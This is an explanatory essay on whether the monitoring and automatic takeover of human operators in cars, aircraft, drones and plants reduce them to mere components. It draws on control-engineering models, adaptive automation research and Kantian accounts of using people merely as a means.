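# Whether human operators become mere components in automated control systems

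## Human operators, control loops and automatic transfer of control

A human operator is a person who controls or supervises a machine or a process. Drivers, pilots, nuclear control room staff and military drone crews are all operators. Operators of older machines did all the monitoring, but many newer machines also measure their operators. For example, a car can track where its driver is looking, and a drone's control station can estimate how busy its operator is. Some of these systems take control away when the operator seems late, mistaken, overloaded or unfit.

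Since the 1940s, engineers have described the operator as one element of a larger system, which they have found useful for calculation. The worry is that monitoring and automatic takeover turn the operator into a mere element in practice. This worry draws on older questions about moral agency, which is the capacity to act for reasons and so to deserve praise or blame, and about responsibility when a person and a machine act together.

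### A loop with a person in it

A room thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the temperature somebody has chosen, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, the thermostat measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The new measurement is feedback, the chosen temperature is the set point, and the system being controlled, here the heater and the room, is the plant. Anything that pushes the plant away from the set point, such as an open window, is a disturbance. The thermostat corrects the drop in temperature without having to detect its cause.

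A person with a thermometer and a switch can replace a thermostat. She reads the temperature, compares it with the one she wants, and works the switch. The rest of the loop stays the same. Steering a car has the same form, but the loop runs faster. The driver sees that the car has drifted left, turns the wheel a little to the right, and sees the result.

Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, a tutorial for engineers, describes how a person fits into a control loop. The person takes in information from displays or the view through the windscreen, the nervous system turns it into muscular movement, and the hands and feet move the controls. The controls act on the machine, and its new state appears on the displays. Bekey writes that, from a system point of view, the person is an information-processing device. In this view, a component is anything that fills a role in the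 system. It is described only by its inputs and outputs, so the mathematics is the same whatever it is made of. Hollnagel and Lind define the control problem in the same terms for a human decision-maker, a computer and a combination of the two, although they add that the combination raises some philosophical problems.

### The operator as an engineering system

Engineers began to model human operators as parts of control systems during the Second World War, when they were designing tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns that a person aimed with a handwheel or a stick. They could not predict how well a gun would follow its target without knowing how the gunner would respond to an error. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the field from 1940 to the 1980s, names Tustin in Britain (1944) and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States (1947) as the first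 to publish models of the operator that used the same equations engineers applied to machines.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik stated most plainly the idea that a human operator is part of the control system. He directed the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge and, according to MRC CBU's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, had a strong interest in both advanced engineering and explaining behaviour. A history from HFES, the American society for human factors research, lists him with Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick among those who studied how a system's design affects a person's performance at the controls. His two papers on the "Theory of the human operator in control systems", published in 1947 and 1948 after his death, were subtitled "The operator as an engineering system" and "Man as an element in a control system". Craik held that an operator corrects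 errors in separate small steps rather than continuously, and two decades later Bekey found considerable evidence for this in some tasks.

Similarly, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947), in an early American text on human engineering, called for research on the capabilities of normal adults as "seeing, hearing, manipulating, talking, and understanding mechanisms". Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, proposed a single theory of control and communication for machines and living organisms. This vocabulary allowed that operators think, since the list includes "understanding", but it could be quite impersonal. A table in Bekey's tutorial, adapted from a 1961 handbook, compares men and machines as if both were equipment. It describes the human as relatively inexpensive, light for the work done, easy to maintain, and able to run on less than 100 watts. It also lists the human as non-expendable and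 interested in personal survival, which is an unusual entry in a comparison of equipment.

Birmingham and Taylor (1954) concluded in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* that a system performs best when its mechanical parts leave the operator to act only as a "simple amplifier", which turns a signal into a proportionally larger one. The evidence suggested to them that the simpler an operator's task is, the more precise and consistent the responses become.

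An example in Bekey's tutorial helps show what the rule spares the operator. In it, someone must keep a marker exactly on a target moving at a steady speed. This takes two integrations, or running totals of past input, somewhere in the loop. A damped joystick provides one, so the person must in effect provide the other. But two integrations combined with a human reaction delay make the loop unstable, so the person must also anticipate by responding to how fast the error is growing as well as to its size. Nobody does this calculus consciously. With enough practice, the hand moves roughly as a device with those properties would move it, but the skill is hard to acquire. Birmingham and Taylor proposed building the difficult operations into the machine. They called relieving the person of the integration "unburdening", and they used "quickening" for a display that shows the effect of each movement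 before a slow vehicle has had time to respond.

They qualified their evidence, saying it held "at least for short periods of activity". A rule for staying on target over the next minute may work poorly for designing somebody's working day, and one might want more than precision from the operator.

A human amplifier also has a delay. In the simplest model of a human controller,

response(t) = K × error(t − T)

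Here t is the present moment, T is the operator's reaction time, and the error is the gap between where the machine should be and where it is. The gain, K, is how strongly the operator corrects an error of a given size. A driver with a high K turns the wheel sharply for a small drift.

The delay can make a correction worsen the error it is meant to reduce. Suppose that T is a quarter of a second and the car sways from side to side twice a second. Each full sway takes half a second, so the correction arrives half a sway late, when the car is already on the other side, and pushes it further out. A larger K makes this worse. Pilots call this pilot-induced oscillation. As early as 1969, the engineer Bekey wrote of the operator as destabilising the system, and remarked that the cure is sometimes for the pilot to give up all attempt at control and let the aircraft settle by itself.

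The version of the model that aerospace engineers widely adopted, which McRuer and Krendel pioneered, adds three time constants:

Y(jω) = K · exp(−jωT) · (1 + jωT_L) / ((1 + jωT_I)(1 + jωT_M))

Y is the operator's output divided by the input, for an input that oscillates at frequency ω. The symbol j is the square root of −1, which lets one number represent both the size and the timing of the response. K and T are the gain and the reaction time as before, and exp(−jωT) is the delay. T_L represents how much the operator anticipates, T_I how much the operator smooths out quick changes, and T_M how slowly nerves and muscles respond. When those three are zero, the equation reduces to the amplifier with a delay.

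Sheridan reports that the more sophisticated models of this family could predict human responses with 95 per cent accuracy, for the one class of behaviour they covered. They are slightly awkward as descriptions of a person, though, because their constants change with the machine. Practised operators adjust to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way each time, and McRuer and his colleagues concluded that engineers should model the two together. The engineers also needed an extra term, the "remnant", for the part of the operator's output that was not linearly related to the input. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) reviewed the evidence that human control is in some respects nonlinear and discontinuous.

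Bekey observed that if the ideal operator is an amplifier, it may be more economical to install an actual amplifier, and that designers of many systems had already done so. But he argued that people do more than the block diagram shows. Even an operator who does no calculus must translate a meter reading into the turn of a crank. People also pick signals out of noise, notice rare events and change their strategy. A jet pilot can change strategy within two to five seconds after the system that steadies the aircraft fails. Bekey even counts the operator's "usual cussedness" among the things that make a person a desirable component. His defence is affectionate, but it still treats the operator as a component, because it justifies keeping a person by listing useful functions and would equally justify using a machine that performed them as well.

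### From controller to supervisor

Computers changed the job that these equations described. In supervisory control, the machine does the work, and the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed. Sheridan describes how operators moved away from the task in stages. At first the operator works on the task by hand, and then through displays and controls. A computer begins to improve the displayed information and run short sequences. Later it answers the operator's queries and closes control loops itself through sensors and motors. The computer then splits into two parts, one near the operator for planning and monitoring and one at the remote site for execution. In the last stage, one person supervises several such processes at once.

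The supervisor gives the system conditional rules, such as "if the sensors show this pattern, do that; otherwise do something else." In the example of the heated room, the person now chooses the temperature instead of acting as the thermostat. Sheridan saw that this role did not fit the older models, which measured performance against goals they took as given, because a supervisor sets the goals. He suggested that deciding what is good and what is not may eventually be the only role left to people.

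Becoming a supervisor was partly a promotion, but the supervisor also inherits whatever the designers could not automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. She was criticising the classic arrangement that leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Sheridan worried about alienation. Operators lose touch with the product, may not understand what the machine will do next, may begin to feel that it is enslaving them, and may abandon responsibility for what it does. He describes two groups within the International Federation of Automatic Control. One modelled the human as another deterministic element, and the other took the side of the worker. The groups agreed that both viewpoints were essential but found them very difficult to combine.

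*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) adopts from Sheridan's later work a distinction between two ways a person and a computer can divide a single function. When they share control, both work on the function at the same time. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, and a lane-keeping system relieves the driver of some effort by adding a small turning force. A driver may also steer while the car manages the speed. When they trade control, the person and the computer take turns, as pilots and their autopilot do during a flight.

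Where the two take turns, somebody or something has to decide when to swap. A scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 gives a way to place the possible answers. In simplified form:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
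7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It settles everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Most of what follows depends on the difference between level 5 and level 6. At level 5 the system acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 up, the person is told about the action only after it has begun, if at all.

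When a person and a computer pursue different goals, the person's input can become a disturbance in the computer's control loop, as an open window is in a heating system's. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R on final approach to Nagoya unintentionally commanded a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs. He decided to land anyway. He knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode, but he pushed the nose down without following the proper procedure for cancelling it. The autopilot countered him because, as Inagaki explains, his force was a disturbance within its loop, and the correct response was a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

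### Adaptive automation

For a long time designers divided the work between people and machines once, when they designed the system. A famous list by Fitts (1951) held that people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines at speed, force and repetition. Inagaki points out that a person's advantage may not last through a long shift or under time pressure. Adaptive automation therefore changes the division between person and machine while the work goes on. The idea took shape in a US Air Force project on cockpit automation at the University of Illinois in 1974. Its investigators found situations in which pilot and computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions, and began to ask why a task should belong permanently to either. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea back further, to the computer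 scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960.

Automation is adaptive only when a criterion for better performance or a more bearable workload prompts the transfer of control. Inagaki imagines pilots who have set up an automatic landing when air traffic control, because of strong winds, sends them to a runway that lacks the equipment for one. They disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, but the automation is not adaptive because no such criterion prompted the change. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call the conditions that set off a change "triggers".

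The simplest trigger for automatic transfer is a critical event, such as a particular situation in which the automation takes over a function from the operator. The Aegis naval defence system has a fully automated mode for when the operator might not complete the necessary actions in time, and another mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button. Such triggers are easy to build, but they rely on a guess about how the operator is coping, since one operator may manage an event that overwhelms another.

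A system can measure the operator's performance and intervene when the score falls too low or an expected action does not come, but by then the help may be late. It can also monitor physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, even when the operator is only watching and does little that can be scored. Designers also use models of the operator to try to anticipate problems. Some models compare a person's actions with known plans to infer their intentions, while others predict when two tasks will compete for the same mental resources. Good models are hard to make. Designers can also combine several triggers for intervention, in the hope that one will compensate for another's errors.

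Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If it is too sensitive, small fluctuations switch control back and forth. Scallen, Hancock and Duley tested cycles of 15, 30 and 60 seconds between manual and automatic control, and Inagaki reports that they found excessively short cycles disrupted performance. The right threshold is meant to keep the operator from being either overloaded or idle. People who only watch a reliable machine tend to lose manual skill, vigilance and their grasp of the situation, and giving them back some of the work from time to time may prevent that.

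Operators can also trigger the transfer of control themselves. O'Hara and Higgins found that the adaptive systems developed by nuclear plant designers all relied on the operator's command to do this. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose between manual, semi-automated and automatic control of normal operations. However, if something abnormal happens, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor, the control system reverts to manual and the operators take over the work it was doing.

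Under the principle of human-centred automation, which Billings and Woods defended, the operator must remain the final authority, and only the operator may decide how and when control changes hands. The principle permits the first five levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and rules out the rest. It forbids machine-initiated transfer of control, which the machine decides on and carries out without the operator's command. Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doubts that it is always best because, as Rouse objected, the person who most needs help has the least attention to spare for requesting it.

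### A driver and a drone operator

O'Hara and Higgins, drawing on work by Inagaki and Sheridan, distinguish two kinds of operator error that an automated system might detect, failing to make a response that the situation needs and making an inappropriate one. For example, a car might track its driver's eyes with a camera and the traffic with sensors. If she does not brake for a queue ahead, the car brakes for her. If she begins to change lanes into the path of a vehicle she has not seen, the steering blocks the move. People may resent the second intervention more, because it stops them from doing something they set out to do.

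A driver's knowledge of the system is likely to be patchy. Inagaki warns that drivers, unlike pilots, often lack training and may not understand the automation in their cars. For instance, a driver may believe that the cruise control has detected a car cutting in ahead, when it is still following the vehicle in front of that one, and wait for her own car to slow down when it does not.

The other operator supervises several drones from a console. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Shaw and colleagues with three drones, in which student volunteers used unarmed aircraft to identify hostile targets and passed the information to an armed one, which then engaged the target. Suppose that sensors on such an operator's head and chest feed a running estimate of his workload. When the estimate rises above a threshold, the system takes over part of his work, perhaps choosing routes, and it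 gives the work back when the estimate falls. The estimate triggers the change even though he has made no mistake and has not asked for help. Unlike the driver, he probably did not choose the equipment, and the people a wrong decision would harm are far away from him.

Three questions about these two people are easily confused: whether the operator is part of the system, whether the operator is a mere component whose own reasons and consent count for nothing there, and who answers for what happens. On Bekey's account every operator is a part, including a driver alone on an empty road in a car with no electronics. That doesn't settle whether the driver's reasons and consent still count once the car can overrule her, or who is to blame for a crash, since a person may have had very little control over a failure and still have to answer for it.

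## What it means to be a mere component

Someone who complains that an operator has become a component may be making a claim about description, function, or treatment. The first claim is that an engineer can model the operator as a component. The second is that the operator has a fixed role that requires no judgment, and that another person or a device could fill it without changing the rest of the system. The third is that the people who run the system treat the operator only as a component and disregard his or her reasons and consent. A mere component is a person whom they treat in this third way.

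Engineers can describe an operator as a component without anybody treating the operator as a mere component, because the description is a fact about a model. An engineer calculating whether a lift cable will hold counts each passenger as a weight and leaves out the passengers' names and errands, which wrongs nobody. Similarly, the equations for a human controller, such as a driver, have no term for consent because consent does not help to predict where the car will be a second later. The same equation could fit a woman driving to visit her sister and a man driving with a gun to his head. Only the man has a moral complaint, and he would have it even if nobody had written the equation.

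A description can still encourage bad treatment. If designers took the amplifier model as a complete account of the operator, and not just as a way to predict tracking errors, they might create a job that leaves the operator nothing to decide, and the fault would lie in that job.

The function a person performs also does not determine how they are treated. A student who takes a dull summer job to pay for a holiday may do exactly what a relay could do, but on fair terms. A militia that forces a captured doctor to treat its wounded disregards her consent, even though the work takes all her judgment and she would be hard to replace. Being easy to replace is not a bad sign by itself. A hospital can swap one anaesthetist for another in minutes, which is good for the patient.

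### Appendages, cogs and reverse centaurs

Critics of industrial machinery have often argued that function and treatment go together in practice. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx called the factory worker the "mere living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. A craftsman moves his tool himself, but in a cotton mill a central engine drives the machines and the worker has to follow their movements. Much of the old skill has passed into the machinery, so newcomers learn the work quickly. Marx observed that because the motion comes from the machinery, the owner can change workers at any time without interrupting production. Manufacturers had shown this between 1848 and 1850 by running their mills with relays of workers.

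Marx moved from how the worker functions to how the worker is treated by comparing two accounts of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, a great enthusiast for it. In the first, workers of many kinds skilfully tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton with "mechanical and intellectual organs", all subordinate to a self-regulating force. Marx pointed out that the workers are in charge in the first account and are only the automaton's conscious organs in the second. He thought the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second was characteristic of its use by capital. So he did not believe that machinery always makes people into appendages. He wrote that workers needed "both time and experience" before they learned to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves.

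In notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that editors later published as *Grundrisse*, Marx (1993) described the workers in an automatic system of machinery as merely its "conscious linkages". But a few pages later, he described the human being as the "watchman and regulator" of production, a role close to what engineers a century later would call supervisory control.

Wiener, who had done as much as anyone to put people and machines under one theory, worried about organisations at least as much as about machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he objected to organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" and deny them their full right as responsible human beings. He thought it then mattered little that the raw material was flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations, which can treat people this way without electronics. In the book's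 first edition, he directed his protest at arrangements in which all orders come from above and none return. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) quotes his remark that those with a "power complex" find the mechanisation of man a simple way to realise their ambitions.

Wiener added that whatever someone uses as an element in a machine is in fact an element in it. This is true of a person's function, but if he meant it as the whole truth about the person, it would undermine his own protest against using people as cogs, because there would be nobody left to wrong. A mere component must therefore be a person who still has reasons and could still refuse, but who works in an organisation that takes no account of either.

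In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari distinguished two relations between people and machines. In social subjection, a person is a worker or user, and the machine is external to them. In machinic enslavement, people are themselves parts of a machine, along with tools or animals, under the direction of a higher unity. In one of their examples, a television viewer who chooses a programme is a user, but is also part of a larger apparatus when supplying it with inputs and outputs. The French word for enslavement here, *asservissement*, is also an engineering term for automatic feedback control, so it is partly technical and less accusatory than the English word.

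Deleuze and Guattari held that the two relations exist side by side in modern societies. This makes it harder to answer the worry by pointing to the choices an operator still has. A driver may choose her route and speed while data about both go to a company whose purposes she does not know. But this shows only that she functions as a part. A viewer who happily joins an audience survey is also part of the apparatus, and she has little to complain about.

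In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2025) calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur", a human head on a strong and tireless body. In a "reverse centaur", the machine is the head and the human is its assistant. He uses the distinction to explain why some people delight in AI and others describe it as an ordeal. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*, Doctorow loves his car's lane-drift warning, which he can turn off whenever he likes. His contrasting case is the driver of an Amazon delivery van, who in his view serves as a peripheral to the van, according to Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*. He says that cameras watch the driver's eyes and mouth, that the driver loses points for looking in the wrong direction and isn't allowed to sing, and that the boss hears about missed quotas.

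The publisher's description of Doctorow's latest book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), adds the example of a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code. The programmer is nominally the supervisor, so Marx's watchman can be a reverse centaur too if the machine sets the pace of the watching.

The lane warning and the van's cameras could use much the same hardware, so Doctorow, like Marx, is objecting to an arrangement between people. His off switch helps identify that arrangement but doesn't quite define it. Many drivers cannot switch off their anti-lock brakes, yet few feel conscripted by them. It also matters whose purposes the device serves and what happens to the driver afterwards.

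### People and machines as partners

Some engineers and psychologists thought designers were already making a flawed comparison between people and components when they divided the work. In *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963), the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to lists like Fitts's, which compare people and machines function by function. He argued that if engineers can specify a task precisely enough to make the comparison, they can usually build a machine to do it, and the person will then tend to look like inferior equipment. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary, since machines are consistent but inflexible and people are flexible but inconsistent. Designers should therefore ask how the two can do a task together. He also wanted jobs to use people's skills and give them real responsibility, because people, unlike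 machines, need a reason to work well.

In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began to develop what they called cognitive systems engineering, which studies the person and the machine together as one unit. They called this unit a joint cognitive system and defined it by what it does, above all by how well it keeps control when circumstances change. Its boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. A driver and a car form a joint system, and for some questions it makes sense to include the road and the traffic signals. On this view, the driver and the car are both parts of a larger system, and the driver is not a component of the car.

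These are better ways to think about design than the comparison of men and equipment that Bekey reprinted, and a designer who follows them will probably leave people more interesting work. They improve how people are described and what they do, but they don't settle how people are treated. A delivery driver and a van complement each other much as Jordan wanted. The van can carry a heavy load of parcels all day, and the driver can get each one from the kerb to the porch. The company needs the driver for that reason, but it could still ignore his consent. Somebody also has to judge the joint system against a goal. Deliveries per hour and getting the driver home safely are both possible goals, and the theory does not determine who chooses between them.

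### The argument from replacement

The case that monitoring and automatic takeover make operators into mere components can be put as a short argument:

1. A system that measures a person against a standard, and replaces him when he falls short, treats him as it treats its other parts.
2. To treat a person in this way is to treat him merely as a means, or to deny him standing as an agent.
3. So the person is a mere component of the system.

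Premise 1 is true if "treats" refers to a procedure. A control system in a chemical plant measures a pump's output pressure, compares it with a set point and switches to the standby pump when the pressure drops below it. The software that takes over a busy drone operator's route planning follows the same steps.

A football manager also measures a striker's performance and replaces him when he tires, but nobody thinks this makes the striker a mere component, because their relationship involves more than that. Unlike a pump, the striker agreed to play under these rules, can be given reasons for the substitution, and can argue about it afterwards. A good argument may change next week's decision. Premise 1 is therefore true in the sense the argument needs only if measuring and replacing is all that happens between the operator and the people who run the system. That may be true in a given cockpit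 or warehouse, but somebody would have to investigate, because the procedure alone does not show it.

A plant's control system may handle the operator and the pump in the same way, but it has no attitude toward either. Any disregard for the operator comes from the people who designed, bought or ordered the system, and they may regard the operator and the pump very differently even though they run both through the same software.

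### What "merely" adds

The language of Premise 2 comes from Immanuel Kant. His formula of humanity, published in 1785, requires everyone to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is essential, because people use each other constantly and mostly without harm. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, cites Kant's example of a mason, whom you may use to build a house while he uses you to earn money. *Never Merely as a Means* distinguishes the formula's negative obligation never to use people merely as means from its positive obligation always to treat them as ends.

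An operator can be used merely as a means only if someone is using the operator. Kleingeld argues that whether you use a person depends on the part they play in your practical reasoning, that is, in your plan for achieving what you want. A causal contribution is not enough. If a friend buys you food while you are asleep, she serves one of your ends, but you have not used her. Whether an operator is being used therefore depends on the plans of the employer, the commander or the manufacturer. The operator may also be the one with the plan, as when a driver who knows she gets distracted buys a car with automatic braking.

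When an automatic system takes over from an operator, this often does not count as using the operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an usher at a concert who pushes a spectator out of the way to stop a child falling from a balcony. The usher treats the spectator as an obstacle, but on some accounts does not use her, because her presence contributes nothing to the rescue. An automatic system that overrides an operator does something similar. At Nagoya, no one's plan for the climb relied on the pilot pushing on the controls. The system stops depending on the operator when it takes over, so it is hard to say that anyone is using him at that point.

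Kant also recognised wrongs that do not involve using someone. One person can show contempt for another, and so fail to treat him as an end, without wanting anything from him. This seems a better basis for a complaint about takeover. An operator pushing a lever usually has a purpose, and a designer who gives her no way to communicate it has failed to consider her as someone with purposes. Whether the failure is serious depends on the case, since there may be no time to consult her, as there was none in the usher's case.

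Monitoring at work is different, because an employer who scores a driver does plan to benefit from the driving. Philosophers disagree about what makes this mere use. On Kleingeld's account, you use someone merely as a means if you use him for your ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his actual consent. The consent must be genuine, so he must be competent to give it and know what end he will serve, how you plan to use him and what that will require of him. Deceit or manipulation invalidates it. Kant said of a servant that "he must also will it", and allowed servants to withdraw their consent and end the contract.

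On this account, whether someone is used merely as a means depends on the person using them, and Kleingeld explains why with an example. A genocidal dictator subjects prisoners to medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely consents for the sake of future patients, but the dictator would have used him anyway. It would be strange to say that she uses every prisoner except him merely as a means. In the same way, a firm that would install cameras whatever its drivers thought is not excused because one driver likes them.

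A driver may consent to a car that brakes automatically in emergencies and still object when it brakes for a plastic bag. Kleingeld notes that a full theory must determine whether consent to a general policy covers its particular applications, but she leaves the question open. The question is hard to avoid for systems that act in half a second, because they would often act too late if they waited for fresh consent. It seems reasonable to count advance consent if the person understood the policy, including its likely mistakes, and can withdraw consent before the next occasion.

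The philosopher Onora O'Neill placed more weight on the power to refuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a person can consent to being used only if he could prevent it by refusing. A mugger's victim may agree to hand over his money, but the mugger will take it either way. An operator who has to accept a monitoring policy on a screen with only one button is in a similar but milder position. The standard objection is that a collapsed jogger cannot refuse resuscitation, yet a passer-by who resuscitates her does nothing wrong. Kleingeld replies that the rescuer is helping the jogger, not using her. The case of a device that levels an aircraft after its pilot faints is similar, at least when its purpose is to save him.

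A person can also be free to refuse but have too much to lose by refusing. Philosophers discuss a mother who agrees to become a rich man's personal slave because he will pay for her children to attend excellent schools. She understands the offer and he has not threatened her, yet many people think he uses her merely as a means. An operator who could resign has some power to refuse, but how much that power is worth depends on what other work is available.

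Sharing a system's goals can also affect whether an operator is a mere component. Kant objected that someone who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender, who does not share his end. According to one interpretation, you cannot share an end if it would frustrate other ends you are unwilling to give up. A healthy patient who plans to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart for transplant. By this test, a driver can easily share the end of not hitting the queue ahead, but he will struggle to share the end of collecting grounds for his own dismissal. The test is too strict as it stands, because a player in a final cannot share his opponent's end of winning, yet the opponent does not wrong him by competing fairly. But it separates help from surveillance fairly well. An operator might also help to set the goals, for instance by helping to decide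 how high the workload estimate must go before software takes over. He may not get the threshold he wants, but his reasons will have had some influence on the system.

Explanation supports both consent and goal-setting. An explanation given beforehand supplies the knowledge that genuine consent requires, and one given afterwards gives the operator something to dispute. European data protection law gives people subject to some fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. This right may not achieve much by itself. A driver who receives a full account of why he lost points is in no better position if he has nobody to reply to.

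Even if someone is clearly being used merely as a means, that may not settle what to do. Kant thought the prohibition on using people this way was absolute, but some philosophers think other moral reasons can outweigh it, for example when a million lives depend on using one person. A bus company that imposed drowsiness detection on unwilling drivers would be relying on a modest version of this view.

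The alternative in premise 2, that the operator loses standing as an agent, is ambiguous. It could mean that a person whom a machine can override no longer acts for reasons, or that she does but nobody listens to them. The militia's doctor has lost standing only in the second sense, since she can reason as well as before but has no say.

### Four cases

A pilot arms a recovery system before take-off. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and she does not respond, the system will pull it up. An engineer can describe her as a component, and the system may do her job for a few seconds, but she is not a mere component, because the goal is hers, she knows what will trigger the system, and she can leave it unarmed. One could object that she does not consent at the moment that matters, when she may be disoriented and pulling the wrong way. This is again the problem of consent to a policy, and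 the case that she consented is about as strong as it could be, because she renews the policy on every flight. It would be weaker if her commander punished pilots who left the system off. She would then be arming it on his orders, and the question would be whether she had agreed to serve under such rules and could challenge them.

A worker who presses a key whenever a light comes on has no sensors on him and no machine to overrule him. He still functions as a component more completely than the pilot does, because a relay and a few centimetres of wire could replace him. Whether he is a mere component depends on whether his reasons count for anything in the factory, which may not be apparent from his job description or his routine keystrokes. Suppose that one day the light comes on and he doesn't press the key because he can see a colleague's hand in the machinery. His reasons count if the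 foreman asks why and thanks him, but not if the foreman records a missed response and docks his pay.

The strongest counterexample to the argument from replacement is the surgeon who asks a colleague to watch her hands during a long operation and take over if they shake. The colleague measures her against a standard and replaces her if she falls short, as premise 1 requires, but she is plainly not a mere component. She made the arrangement herself because she wants the patient to live.

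A colleague who watches a surgeon for tremor can tell a tremor from a shiver and can listen when she says that the room is cold. If a motion sensor does the watching instead, and a robotic arm holds her instrument still when the tremor passes a limit, she loses something, because she cannot explain a shiver to a sensor. But she still has some control if she chose the sensor, and perhaps the limit, and can change the limit before the next operation. With the same arm steadying her hand, she would be much closer to a mere component if the hospital had imposed the sensor, set the limit without asking her and refused to discuss false alarms.

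The delivery driver cannot refuse the camera that scores him. His work is more varied than the key-presser's, since he has to handle traffic, dogs and badly numbered houses, but his is the strongest of the four cases if the complaint is about treatment rather than function. The company uses his driving for its own ends, did not make the camera conditional on his agreement, and may use the score against him. His employer could answer that he signed a contract that mentioned the camera and is free to resign. On Kleingeld's account that is relevant, but it is not enough if the firm would have disregarded his refusal wherever it could, and it matters even less if every other employer in town has the same cameras.

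Some uses of the camera are easier to defend than others. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, discusses Wiener's principle that the compulsion a community requires should produce "no unnecessary infringement of freedom". Wiener was writing about communities and states, but the principle fits employers reasonably well. A rule against singing almost certainly violates it, but a camera that detects closed eyes might satisfy it, because other road users have a strong interest in whether the driver is awake.

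By the strict definition, a driver monitored by cameras is a mere component only if his reasons and consent count for nothing, and few workplaces are that bad. If he loses points for looking away from the road, but a dispatcher restores them when he explains that he was checking on a child at the kerb, he has some standing, though perhaps not much. If the deduction is final and nobody reads his explanation, he has no standing, however accurate the cameras are.

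## When the system monitors the operator

A machine can depend on an operator for years without measuring her. A person doing a thermostat's job by hand, for example, only reads a thermometer and works a switch. Monitoring adds information that the operator does not send on purpose. Along with her commands, the system receives data on her blinks, pulse or brain activity, and it may act on that data before she makes a mistake or takes any action.

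Monitoring operators gives the complaint that they are treated as components a new basis. An employer who judges an operator by results can ignore what she is thinking as long as the aircraft stays level, but designers who make a system respond to her attention make her mental state part of the job. The system's reading of her state of mind may also differ from her own.

### An index of engagement

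As cockpits became more automated, pilots spent less time flying and more time monitoring. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center used the term "hazardous states of awareness" for the daydreaming, boredom and tunnelled attention described in aviation safety reports. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described a system that changed the mix of manual and automatic work according to the operator's brain signals. They originally intended it to evaluate designs for automated flight decks, not pilots.

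The system used the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. A computer separates the recording into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, of the signal in each. The bands that mattered were theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Earlier research had associated beta with arousal, and more alpha and theta with low workload or poor attention. The index that worked best combined all three:

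engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose an operator's beta power is 6 in some unit, her alpha power 10 and her theta power 8. The index is 6/18, or one third. If she grows drowsy and her beta falls to 4 while her alpha rises to 12, the index drops to 4/20, or one fifth.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students, because the original had only six participants. Their task was to use a joystick to hold a drifting marker in the centre of a screen, much like the tracking tasks that wartime engineers had modelled. The system ran in a cycle:

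1. Electrodes at four places on the top and back of the head pick up the EEG.
2. A computer calculates the index over the first 40 seconds, and then updates it every two seconds.
3. The computer works out whether the index is rising or falling.
4. If the index is falling, the participant has to do the tracking. If it is rising, the computer does the tracking and the participant watches.
5. The change of task affects the participant's engagement, which changes the next reading.

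This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, with manual work in place of the heater. Pope and colleagues also reversed the rule, so that a rising index brought more manual work and a falling one brought less. They judged each candidate index by how stable operation was under the first rule and how unstable it was under the second. That test is sensible for choosing a quantity to control, but it is a slightly odd way to choose a measure of a mental state, because an index can respond to the switching exactly as a feedback loop requires without matching what the operator would call being engaged.

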